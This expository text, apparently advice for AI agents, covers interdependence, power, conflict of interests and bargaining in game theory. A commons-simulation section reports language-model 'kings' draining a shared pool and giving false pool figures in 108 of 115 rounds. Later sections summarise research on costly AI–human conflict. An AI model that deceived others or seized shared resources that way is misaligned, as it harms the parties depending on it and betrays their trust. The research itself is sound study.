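Here $v_1$ is always player 1's payoff measured by its real preferences, $u_1$. The brackets list the preferences that players 1 and 2 act on. The numerator is what player 1 would lose if it acted on player 2's preferences. The denominator is the difference between player 1's payoff when both players act on player 1's preferences and its payoff when both act on player 2's. With more players, the measure averages over the preferences of the others.

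In one of their examples, chance gives player 1 a whole cake 90% of the time. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a division, which player 1 can only accept or reject, and if player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1 accepts because it has nothing to gain by refusing. Player 1 expects 90% of the cake but has a power of zero, because its preferences never affect the result. By the same formula, player 2 expects 10% and has the maximum power of 1. These values correctly show who shapes the decision, but they would badly mislead an agent that used them to judge who was better off or who needed a deal.

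In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's one-step adversarial power is (1 − 0)/(5 − 0), or 0.2. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) uses a similar thought experiment to measure something closer to control over another's outcomes. It takes the difference between what a player gets when its partner is devoted to it and what it gets when its partner is out to harm it. It then divides this by the difference between what the player gets when everybody helps it and what it gets when everybody, itself included, works against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a devoted partner defects and gets 5, while one facing a hostile partner defects and gets 1, so the measure is (5 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.8. Unlike one-step adversarial power, this measure includes the benefits that the players withhold from each other when both defect.

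De Luca objects that Görlach and Motz leave researchers to choose which alternative preferences are relevant. This objection has limited force, because Görlach and Motz's final formula uses only the preferences of the players in the game. A more practical problem with both measures is that they require predicting how everyone would act under motives that nobody has. To calculate either measure, an agent needs the whole payoff table and a reliable theory of the other players, whereas the table of possible gains and losses above requires only the payoffs.

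### Reciprocity between unequal partners

Repetition can sustain cooperation between equals because each has something to lose. Colnaghi and colleagues examine what happens when one party has less to lose than the other. In their model, cooperating costs either party *c*. It gives the partner (1 + *a*)*b* when the stronger party does it and (1 − *a*)*b* when the weaker party does, where *b* is the average benefit and *a* is the power asymmetry. The payoff table for the stronger and weaker parties above is the case *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *a* = 0.5. Each party either reciprocates (it cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move) or always defects. If δ is again the probability of another round, mutual reciprocity is stable when

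$$\delta > \frac{c}{(1-a)\,b}$$

In the example, the stronger party earns 1 per round from mutual cooperation, for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), or 5 once by defecting, so it needs δ to be above 0.8 to prefer cooperation. The weaker party earns 11 per round from mutual cooperation or 15 once by defecting, so it needs δ to be above only 0.27. For two equal partners who each gave 10, the threshold would be 0.4. Once *a* reaches 0.6, the stronger party no longer has a positive payoff from mutual cooperation, and no amount of repetition can sustain it. Mutual defection is stable at every level of asymmetry.

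The stronger party is the one with a reason to defect, because the weaker one can't offer it much. The model holds the total benefit constant, so the stronger party receives less as its power grows, and only this drop in what it receives raises the threshold. If the stronger party gave 15 and received 10, the threshold would be 0.4 again. A weaker party therefore has more to gain from finding something else the stronger one values than from threatening to withdraw the little it now gives.

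Colnaghi and colleagues also examine when noticing power is useful. They let individuals move between strong and weak positions, and compare strategies that ignore power with strategies that treat equals, stronger partners and weaker partners differently. Noticing power hardly ever helped in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It did help in the snowdrift game, where one party's work is enough to benefit both and doing it alone is better than leaving it undone. When repetition was not too likely, the winning strategy reciprocated with equals and stronger partners and defected against weaker ones, which let individuals leave the work to whoever was weaker. Everyone in the model takes a turn in each position, so the disadvantages of being weaker even out. They would not even out for an agent that was always the weaker party.

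In most experiments with people, asymmetry reduced cooperation. In the studies that Colnaghi and colleagues review, people cooperated less in asymmetric prisoner's dilemmas than in symmetric ones, and those with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect. Showing people the payoff table raised cooperation in symmetric games but lowered it in asymmetric ones, so making interdependence visible may not help unequal partners. Power from a greater ability to punish increased cooperation in one experiment where players could choose how much to contribute, but not in another where they could only cooperate or defect. The model's formula covers unequal benefits, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for every kind of power.

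### A commons with a boss or a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested language models in SovSim, a simulation adapted from an experiment with people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four agents running the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The group can therefore take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. Taking another $12 therefore raises the agent's own payoff by 1, because it gains 4 from what it took and loses 3 from what was left, and lowers each other agent's payoff by 3.

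In the equal condition, all four choose at once. A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth condition, only the king sees the true size of the pool and tells the others a figure that may be false. A king who finds $60 and takes it all earns 20 in that round instead of 15, costs each of the others 15 and destroys the pool.

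Borah ran each model five times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all twelve rounds, for the six models in the main analysis.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
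| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five more models included, the survival rate was 35% lower under a boss than among equals, 73% lower under a king and 87% lower under a king who could misreport. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to be responsible, since the results hardly changed when Borah replaced them with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much either, since GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions and then emptied the pool in the first round as king.

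GPT-5 is the most informative case. As boss, it took about $30 nearly every round, twice an equal share of the sustainable total. Its workers took about $9 each, so the group stayed just under $60 and the pool survived. With a GPT-5 king, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Yet the king took less than the boss in the first round ($25.80 on average), and over whole runs the two took almost the same fraction of what the others had left them (37.5% and 37.3%). The subordinates' behavior differed more. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable total in 8% of their decisions under the boss and 64% under the king. In the written reasoning that Borah sampled, GPT-5's peasants tended to treat cooperation as futile when nothing limited the king. The amount the king could take seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount it took, which fits Emerson's view of power as a potential.

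This complicates Borah's interpretation that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool. The evidence for it is a correlation of −0.86, across the eleven models, between the fraction the leader took and the number of rounds the pool survived. Part of that correlation arises because everything the leader takes shrinks the pool. Averaging over the rounds played also contributes, because a single large withdrawal counts in full if the game ends in round one but only as a twelfth if it comes in round twelve. In runs that Borah shows in detail, for example, the GPT-4o kings took modest amounts for eleven rounds and about $75 in the last, explaining that there was no longer a future to protect.

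Five runs are enough to support some of these comparisons but not others. GPT-5's split of five survivals against five collapses would rarely happen by chance. But a model whose pool really survived 30% of the time would still show five collapses in a row about once in six tries, so the true survival rate may be above zero where the table shows zero. o3's average survival fell from 12 rounds among equals to 7.2 under a king, but its runs varied so much that the difference is not statistically significant. Kings who could misreport gave false figures in 108 of 115 rounds, but this ability did not detectably shorten the pool's life beyond what an unlimited king had already done (3.8 rounds against 4.5, over six models).

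None of the eleven models is among the strongest of late 2026, and they differed so much that their survival rates are a poor guide to newer models. The comparison of boss and king should apply better to newer models, because the rules differ only in the $30 limit, and across the six models the pool lasted 8.2 rounds with the limit and 4.5 without it. The subordinates were also in an unusually weak position because they couldn't talk, punish or leave. Wanting less was the only one of Emerson's ways to reduce a power advantage still open to them.

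## Conflict of interests

Two parties' interests conflict to the extent that what is better for one is worse for the other, regardless of how they feel about each other. For example, two teams that share a microscope have a conflict of interests if both need it on Tuesday morning, even if they are on excellent terms. If one needs it on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, they have no conflict over the bookings, however much they dislike each other, unless one team starts to enjoy the other's delays.

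People also argue when their interests agree. Suppose one team believes that the microscope needs two hours to cool down and the other believes it needs half an hour. Both want the correct figure, so the manual can settle the matter. If both want back-to-back slots but each waits for the other to book first, an announcement fixes the problem. Neither remedy would work if both teams wanted the same Tuesday morning slot, because their interests would then conflict. An agent therefore has to know which problem it faces before it chooses a remedy.

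### The shared and opposed parts of a game

Every two-player game is the sum of a game in which both players always receive the same payoff and a game in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that there is only one way to make this split. If *A* and *B* are the two players' payoffs in a cell, then

$$A = \frac{A+B}{2} + \frac{A-B}{2} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{A+B}{2} - \frac{A-B}{2}$$

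Half the sum is the shared part, and half the difference is the opposed part. In the prisoner's dilemma, they are as follows.

| Row's action, column's action | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each player's payoff has a variance of 3.6875, of which 0.5625 (about 15%) is shared and 3.125 (about 85%) is opposed. When both players' payoffs have equal variance, as here, the correlation between them is the shared fraction minus the opposed fraction, or about −0.69. (Each player's dependence in this game is also 85%, but this is a coincidence.) In the stag hunt, the shared and opposed parts each have a variance of 1.125, so the correlation is zero.

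Kalai and Kalai use the split to find a settlement for players who can pay each other. This is their example, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Bottom** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, the row player would choose the bottom row and the column player would respond with the right column, for payoffs of 300 and 100. The largest shared part is 340, in the bottom-left cell. In the opposed part, the row player can guarantee itself at most 100. The settlement therefore gives the row player 340 + 100 = 440 and the column player 340 − 100 = 240. To reach it, they play the bottom-left cell and the row player pays the column player 160. Each ends up 140 better off than without an agreement, although their interests still conflict over the size of the payment.

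### What a correlation leaves out

The stag hunt's correlation of zero could easily mislead an agent, because both hunters prefer the same cell. Their common interest in catching the stag raises the correlation, and the two cells in which one hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing lower it back to zero. The correlation is also zero for the siblings poking each other in the car, who would both gain if both stopped, and for the two fruit pickers in separate orchards, who have nothing to gain from each other.

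A more negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean there is less to gain from cooperating. Suppose the four possible outcomes are worth (0, 10), (8, 9), (9, 8) and (10, 0) to the two parties. The correlation is −0.61, which is weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma, but no outcome is better for both parties than any other. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

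The correlation also leaves out which actions lead to which outcomes. The table below contains the same four pairs of payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, so its correlation is also −0.69.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Here the column player does better by choosing left whatever the row player does, and the row player's best response to left is top. Two entirely selfish players would get 3 each without trust, promises or repeated play. An agent should therefore work out which outcome the parties are likely to reach on their own and look for one that both would prefer.

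Anatol Rapoport's index measures how much the players' interests conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, with lower values meaning more conflict. It takes what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, and divides it by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for being exploited. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the index is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 estimates of the correlation between trust and cooperation in social dilemmas, and found that it was stronger where the conflict was larger. An agent in a high-conflict dilemma therefore has more reason to find out whether its partner trusts it.

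### Potential and harmonic games

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits games into parts based on incentives, or what each player would gain by changing its own action. The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff depends only on what others do. In a two-player table, this is the player's average payoff plus partner control. The rest is the sum of a potential part and a harmonic part.

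In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. If mutual cooperation has a potential of 0, the potential is 2 when one player defects and 3 when both do. Each time a player improves its own payoff, the potential rises, so in a finite game these improvements must eventually stop. Every finite potential game therefore has at least one equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise.

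In a harmonic game, players who keep improving their own payoffs cycle through the same choices without settling. Candogan and colleagues give the example of two drivers choosing between two roads, where one wants to share a road and the other wants to avoid sharing. Whichever roads they pick, one of them would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

This can help an agent decide whether to reveal its plans. If the players have the same number of actions, the harmonic part is half the difference between their joint controls. The stag hunters have identical joint control, so the harmonic part is zero, and either hunter can safely announce its choice. The drivers have exactly opposite joint control, so the driver who wants to be alone would be foolish to announce which road it will take.

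Most games have both a potential and a harmonic part. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) gives an example that mixes a potential game and a harmonic game in varying proportions. At equilibrium, players choose fixed actions if the potential game's weight exceeds five sixths, and randomise if it is lower. This threshold is specific to the example, but it illustrates how a modest harmonic part can make behaviour unpredictable.

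Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part of a game as capturing common interests and the harmonic part as capturing conflict. It is risky for an agent to rely on these descriptions, because the prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic part, and the harm that defection does to the partner is in the nonstrategic part. Three games illustrate why this matters. In each, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 4, but the effect on the partner differs from game to game.

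| Effect of cooperating on the partner | Both cooperate | One cooperates (cooperator, defector) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10 | 6, 6 | −4, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Gains 4 | 0, 0 | −4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Loses 4 | −8, −8 | −4, −4 | 0, 0 |

A selfish player gains 4 by defecting in every case, so all three games have the same potential and harmonic parts. Yet the top row is a prisoner's dilemma, the middle row is a game of pure conflict, and the bottom row is a game of pure common interest in which both players want everybody to defect. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) therefore lists the prisoner's dilemma as equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. The equivalence is exact only when a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the partner does, but in the usual prisoner's dilemma table the gain is 2 or 1, depending on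 the partner's choice.

Candogan and colleagues prefer their own split to half-sums and half-differences because it separates incentives from the nonstrategic part, the payoffs that don't affect anyone's choice. This makes it better for predicting what selfish players will do. But an agent judging whether cooperation is worth arranging needs the nonstrategic part too. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only this part can turn any game into one whose fixed-action equilibria are exactly the outcomes that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off.

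### Comparing payoffs between parties

Half the sum of two payoffs is meaningful only if both are in the same unit. Suppose an agent records the column player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma using a smaller unit, so that every number is ten times larger. Neither player's preferences change and the correlation stays at −0.69, but the shared part rises from 15% of the variance to 43%. The harmonic part also depends on the units. If one stag hunter's numbers are ten times larger, the two joint controls become unequal and a harmonic part appears, even though both hunters still want to match.

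An agent can compare the parties' payoffs in money if they can pay each other and value money similarly. Kalai and Kalai assume that players can make such payments. Otherwise, an agent could rescale both parties' payoffs to have the same variance. This removes the effect of the units, but treats a party with almost nothing at stake as if it had as much to lose as one facing ruin. Asking which of two outcomes each party prefers is safer, because the answer doesn't depend on the units.

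### Measuring conflict from play

Games such as Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, have too many possible moves for a payoff table. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov et al., 2024) instead estimates shared interests from simulated play. Its method, shared interests correlation analysis, simulates the game many times from the current position, with every agent acting as it normally would. After each simulated turn, it records each agent's rewards so far plus an estimate of its prospects. The score for two agents is the correlation between these totals.

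This differs from the correlation in a payoff table because it weights each outcome by how often it occurs. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma independently cooperate 90% of the time, the correlation falls from −0.69 to −0.88, because most of the remaining variation comes from one player exploiting the other. If they always either both cooperate or both defect, it rises to +1. An agent that used the score to measure conflict of interests could therefore find severe conflict between two players who usually cooperate.

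Orner and colleagues' experiments also show the effect of behaviour. In one game, three language-model agents exchange private messages about a robbery, and then each declares the others innocent or guilty. When the agents played a con artist, a politician and a trusting "simple person", the scores fitted the researchers' prediction that the politician and the simple person would side against the con artist. When a second politician replaced the con artist under the same rules, the scores showed a balanced mixture of cooperation and competition.

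Orner and colleagues asked a strong player and an intermediate player to name friends and enemies in 30 Diplomacy positions. They compared these choices with rankings based on the correlation scores, chance, and how much territory each player held. An agreement score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Player and question | Chance | Territory | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
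| Strong player, friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate player, enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Intermediate player, friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The correlation did best every time, though not by much for the strong player's friends. This is decent evidence that it tracks what people mean by friends and enemies in the game, but weaker evidence that it tracks underlying interests, because the players judged those interests from the same positions and had no payoff table to check against.

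A score near zero is the hardest to interpret. Orner and colleagues note that it can mean either indifference or a relationship too complicated for a correlation to capture. They treat the score as a measure of friendliness only where one agent's actions can affect the other's payoff, so it doesn't measure friendliness between the two ice-cream sellers in the rain.

Moderately negative scores can also be misleading in larger groups. Dafoe and colleagues note that when there are three or more players, their payoffs can't be perfectly opposed in every pair. In a group of *n*, the average correlation between pairs can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1), which is only about −0.17 for seven players. An agent that interpreted −0.17 as mild conflict would be wrong if the seven were dividing a fixed total.

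### Trading across issues

Negotiators can have completely opposed interests on every issue and still make a deal that benefits both. Suppose two teams must decide who gets the microscope on Tuesday mornings and who gets the technician's help. Team A values the mornings at 70 and the technician at 30. Team B's values are the other way round.

| Agreement | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| A gets both | 100 | 0 |
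| A gets the mornings, B the technician | 70 | 70 |
| Each gets half of both | 50 | 50 |
| B gets the mornings, A the technician | 30 | 30 |
| B gets both | 0 | 100 |

If the teams discuss one issue at a time, each can gain only at the other's expense, and compromising halfway on both issues gives them 50 each. If each team concedes the issue it cares less about, both can get 70.

Negotiation researchers call the assumption that hides this trade the fixed-pie belief. Team A might suppose that B also values the mornings at 70 and the technician at 30. Every division would then seem to be worth 100 in total, so an even split would seem as good as any other. B would also accept 50, so the agreement would not reveal A's mistake.

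Team A could test its belief by offering B two packages that are equally good for A. In the first, A gets all the mornings and B gets the technician. In the second, A gets the technician and four sevenths of the mornings, and B gets the remaining mornings. Both are worth 70 to A. If B had A's priorities, both would be worth 30 to B, so B would have no reason to prefer either. Given B's actual priorities, the first is worth 70 to B and the second about 13. If B clearly preferred the first package, A would learn that the pie was not fixed.

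The teams also need a way to make their concessions depend on each other. Suppose A controls the technician and B controls the mornings. If both hand over what they control, they get 70 each, and if neither does, they get 30 each. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same Rapoport index of 0.4 as before. Once the teams find the trade, they know what they could gain, but they still need a binding agreement or a reason to trust each other.

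### Why rational parties still fight

Suppose two firms dispute a contract worth 100. If they go to trial, the winner gets everything and each firm pays 20 in costs. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 30 from a trial, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than 30. It is therefore puzzling that rational parties ever go to court, or to war.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines costly conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human capabilities). It defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than some other available outcome. Its list of the causes of such conflict builds on James Fearon's 1995 explanation of war.

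**Private information.** Suppose firm B knows whether its evidence is strong, giving it a 70% chance of winning, or weak, giving it 30%, but firm A doesn't. B expects 50 from a trial with strong evidence and 10 with weak evidence. A can make only one final offer. If it offers 50, B will accept either way, and A keeps 50. If it offers 10, B will accept if its evidence is weak, and A keeps 90. But if B's evidence is strong, the firms will go to trial, which is worth only 10 to A. The low offer is better for A whenever it thinks the chance of strong evidence is below one half, so some disputes will end in a trial that both firms would have preferred to avoid.

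B can't prevent this just by announcing that its evidence is strong, because it would make the same announcement if the evidence were weak. It could show A the documents, but they may contain trade secrets. Clifton and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems might solve such problems by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. Each side would still need evidence that it was inspecting a true copy.

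Accurate inference would remove this cause, since A would offer 50 when B's evidence is strong and 10 when it is weak, and B would accept. But a partial improvement in inference can make trials more frequent. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 60% chance that B's evidence is strong, so it offers 50 and there is never a trial. If A then gets a test that correctly identifies B's evidence 80% of the time, a result of "weak" lowers the chance that the evidence is strong to 27%, and A makes the low offer. Trials now occur 12% of the time. A would still want the test, because it raises A's expected payoff from 50 to 58. Clifton and colleagues give a similar warning about partial improvements in agents' ability to make commitments and disclose information.

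**Inability to commit.** Parties can know everything about each other and still fight if neither can rely on the other's promises. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. In another example from Clifton and colleagues, two countries want the same indivisible holy site. A lottery would be less destructive than a war, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result. A country may also attack a rival that is about to become stronger. The rival would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would make it keep that promise. More accurate inference doesn't help here, and may even make the attack more likely by confirming that the rival is growing stronger. The parties need enforceable contracts or some other way to bind themselves.

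*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between people and artificial general intelligence. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and AI systems are hard to interpret. Their capabilities could also increase suddenly, which would make it hard for either side to strike a credible bargain.

**Incompatible commitments.** The ability to commit can itself cause conflict. If each firm binds itself in advance to accept no less than 60, they will go to trial even if both know all the facts. Better prediction helps if one firm sees the other's commitment in time and adapts, but not if each expects the other to give way. Clifton and colleagues suggest commitments with a fallback, so that incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining instead of conflict.

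**Spite.** A party may value the other's losses for their own sake. Suppose each firm subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. In the dispute with even chances, each firm will now accept no less than 43, up from 30, and the range of possible settlements shrinks from 40 points to about 13. If each firm cares as much about hurting the other as about its own payoff, only an even split is as good as a trial for both. Clifton and colleagues think spite this extreme is unlikely, but milder spite makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous because it leaves less room for agreement. They also warn that training could produce spite by selecting the agents that do best relative to their opponents.

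A party can also have practical reasons to cause harm. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, define a party's stake in another, *s*, as the share of the other's gains or losses that eventually comes back to it. An action that changes the actor's payoff by $w_a$ and the other's by $w_r$ is worthwhile when

$$w_a + s\,w_r > 0$$

Selfish conflict occurs when an actor benefits from something that harms the other. Gaining 1 while the other loses 5 is worthwhile whenever *s*, the actor's stake in the other's success, is below 0.2, so selfish conflict can occur even when that stake is slightly positive. Spiteful conflict occurs when the actor accepts a loss to harm the other. Losing 1 to make the other lose 5 is worthwhile only when *s* is below −0.2, as it might be between two firms competing for the same customers.

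Better inference can correct an actor's mistaken belief about its stake in others, but it can't remove a taste for harm or a stake that is truly negative. Stewart and colleagues argue that people often misjudge their stake when they judge individuals by their group. Suppose an actor has a stake of +0.5 in half the members of a group and −0.5 in the other half, but believes its stake is negative in 80% of them. It will estimate its average stake at −0.3 and find it worthwhile to give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce any member's payoff by 5. If it learned the true proportion, its estimate would rise to 0, and attacking members at random would no longer be worthwhile. But if it could identify each member correctly, it would spare the half in whom its stake is positive and keep attacking the others.

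## Perceived interdependence and its traces in speech and behaviour

People act on what they believe about an interaction, but their outcomes depend on its structure. An agent dealing with people therefore needs to know both their beliefs and the actual structure.

Suppose that in a stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 if both hunt stag, while hunting hare always gives 3. One hunter wrongly believes that the other would get 5 by hunting hare while their partner hunts stag. Hunting hare would then be the other's best choice whatever the mistaken hunter did, so the mistaken hunter hunts hare too, and both get 3 instead of 4. An AI agent that knew only the actual payoffs might suggest that the hunters promise to hunt stag, but this won't persuade someone who thinks the other would profit by breaking the promise. If the agent knew only about the mistaken belief, it might propose an enforceable contract,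 which these hunters don't need. If it knew both, it could show the mistaken hunter the correct payoff.

When the agent's view of a situation differs from a person's, it should first consider that the person may be right. For example, a researcher may know that taking the Tuesday slot would damage a friendship, which the booking records don't show. If the person is wrong, asking questions often helps. Columbus and Molho report that inexperienced negotiators often overestimate the conflict at first (the fixed-pie belief is the extreme case), but can learn the true structure by asking questions or from outcomes over time.

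The opposite mistake is more awkward to correct. If the other team hasn't realised that both teams need Tuesday morning, telling them may make them less accommodating. But if nobody tells them, they may agree to something they would have refused had they known.

An agent can also change perceptions without changing the payoffs. In experiments that Columbus and Molho review, calling a game "Stock Market" instead of "Community" affected how much conflict people saw in it, and these perceptions at least partly caused their behaviour. But a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma still gets 0 if the other player defects, even if the game has a friendlier name, so an agent should choose words that make the structure clearer without making it look better than it is.

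### Asking people

Asking people is the simplest way to find out what they perceive, and the Situational Interdependence Scale is the main questionnaire for this. Gerpott and colleagues started with 242 statements describing situations on the six dimensions of interdependence theory. Ten scholars who knew the theory helped them cut the list to 72, twelve for each dimension. Two groups of about 300 Americans then described a recent situation from their own lives and rated how well each statement fitted it.

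If people perceive a dimension, those who agree with statements at its high end should disagree with statements at its low end. For coordination, agreement with the two sets of statements was positively correlated (0.24 and 0.34 in the two groups). The answers also overlapped heavily with those about mutual dependence, and even the experts had trouble sorting the statements, so the researchers dropped the dimension.

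The power statements also failed this test at first, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.38. Because the experts had sorted these statements correctly, the researchers suspected the format. They replaced the statements with questions about who had more control, answered on a scale from "definitely the other" to "definitely myself", and the correlation between high-power and low-power answers became −0.81. They didn't try a second format for coordination, so its failure is decent evidence that people struggle to put coordination into words, but weaker evidence that they can't perceive it.

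The final scale has 30 items, six for each of the five remaining dimensions, and a short version has ten. Two of the dimensions, mutual dependence and future interdependence, are hard to separate in everyday life. Ratings of the two correlated at 0.72 in situations that people recalled, but only at 0.20 in a game with a stranger they would never meet again. People usually depend on those they will see again, so an agent that learned only from everyday examples could easily mistake one dimension for the other.

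Gerpott and colleagues compared their scale with DIAMONDS, a rival model that describes all kinds of situations by eight features, such as duty, adversity and deception. They had 280 people play one of two games. In both, the participant had 100 lottery tickets and could give any number to a partner, who received double that number. The partner had the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma but could only accept the tickets in the dictator game.

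DIAMONDS alone explained 11% of the variance in how many tickets people gave. Adding the five interdependence dimensions explained another 24%, mostly because people gave less when they saw more conflict. When the interdependence dimensions were entered first, DIAMONDS added a statistically insignificant 3%. This is a good result for the interdependence scale, but it had an advantage because the two games differed mainly in their interdependence. People also rated the game after choosing, so some of those who kept their tickets may have reported more conflict to justify keeping them.

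The ratings followed the games' actual structure fairly well. The two players' payoffs have a correlation of −1 in the dictator game, where people rated conflict at 3.25 on a five-point scale, and −0.8 in this prisoner's dilemma, where they rated it at 2.66. Their ratings of mutual dependence were less accurate. The partner in the dictator game can't affect the participant's payoff at all, yet participants rated mutual dependence at 3.64, above the middle of the scale. They seem to have counted the partner's dependence on them. To find out whether two people need each other, an agent should therefore ask about each person's dependence on the other separately.

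Answers also depend on who gives them. In a Dutch sample of 330 people who each rated two situations about twelve days apart, stable differences between people accounted for 36–39% of the variance in perceived conflict, but only about 13% of the variance in perceived power. Someone who reports a serious conflict may tend to report serious conflicts in general, so an agent should compare the report with that person's earlier ones where it can.

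### Perceptions in daily life

Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, used the short scale outside the laboratory. They messaged participants seven times a day for a week, at random times between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., to ask about the latest situation they had shared with somebody. One study collected 6,766 reports from 139 romantic couples about situations with their partner. The other collected 7,248 reports from 284 individuals about situations with anyone.

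People rarely reported serious conflicts of interest. They rated conflict above the midpoint in 7% of situations in the couples study and 9% in the other study, and rated power as exactly equal in 78% and 69%, respectively. The most common combination of ratings was similar to people's ratings of the stag hunt. But people who care about each other or expect to meet again may experience a prisoner's dilemma as having little conflict, so these ratings don't show that most situations in life are stag hunts. In interdependence theory's terms, participants may have reported the effective situation rather than the given one.

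An agent can't infer much about the structure of a particular conversation from the type of relationship either. People rated their own power at 2.73 with supervisors and about 3 with everyone else, and saw more conflict with strangers (2.41) than with romantic partners (2.10). But the type of relationship explained only about 1% of the variance in each dimension.

The couples study also shows how far two people agree about the same event. Coders matched the partners' written descriptions and found 1,781 situations that both had reported. Across all the questions, the similarity between the two partners' answers was 0.81, but it fell to 0.33 once Columbus and colleagues allowed for the fact that most situations get similar ratings from everybody. For single dimensions, the correlations between partners were 0.30 for conflict, 0.27 for power and 0.15 for mutual dependence. Some of the disagreement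 is noise from scales with only two questions each. Even so, an agent that asked one partner would know little about the other's view.

Perceived conflict was the best predictor of cooperation. When one partner saw more conflict, the other reported that this partner had behaved less helpfully (standardised coefficient −0.13). The effect is small, but it can't come from one person answering both questions consistently, because the two measures come from different people. In situations with high mutual dependence, the effect was stronger when the person who saw the conflict felt more powerful (−0.21) than when they felt less powerful (−0.12). Power had no reliable effect by itself. An agent that finds a conflict should therefore also find out who feels in control.

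The individuals also played four games in the laboratory and rated each one before learning the result. Chicken has the same ranking of outcomes as the snowdrift game, in which each player would rather leave the work to the other. In the maximising difference game, a player who defects gains only a lead over the partner. The index of correspondence below runs from −1 (complete conflict) to +1 (complete agreement).

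| Game | Index | Perceived conflict (1–5) | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.80 | 3.23 | 56% |
| Chicken | 0.20 | 3.20 | 79% |
| Stag hunt | 0.20 | 2.25 | 82% |
| Maximising difference | 0.80 | 2.12 | 89% |

The index is the same for chicken and the stag hunt, but people saw much more conflict in chicken. Their view is reasonable, since both stag hunters prefer the same outcome, while each chicken player wants the other to give way. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people respond more to the risk of exploitation than to the risk of mistrust. An agent that treated every gap between its index and people's ratings as human error would be wrong here.

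Perceived conflict alone is not enough to predict how often people cooperate. People saw almost exactly as much conflict in the game of chicken as in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated 23 percentage points more often in chicken. The likely reason is that a player who expects the other to defect gets a higher payoff by cooperating in chicken, but by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Face, body and voice

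People won't keep filling in questionnaires while they negotiate, so researchers have looked for signs of perceived interdependence in behaviour. Gerpott and colleagues showed 177 people one of two drawings of a standing person facing a seated one. Participants saw more conflict when the figures had their arms crossed (3.02 against 2.65). They also felt more powerful when they imagined themselves as the standing person (3.40 against 2.96). The study shows what observers infer from posture, but not whether they are right. Columbus and Molho note that people who judge power from voices may rely too heavily on cues that don't indicate it.

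Emotions are also ambiguous cues, and there are legal limits on inferring them. In the Dutch sample, people who saw more conflict reported more anger, sadness and disgust. Anger also rose with perceived mutual dependence and with uncertainty about what the other person wanted.

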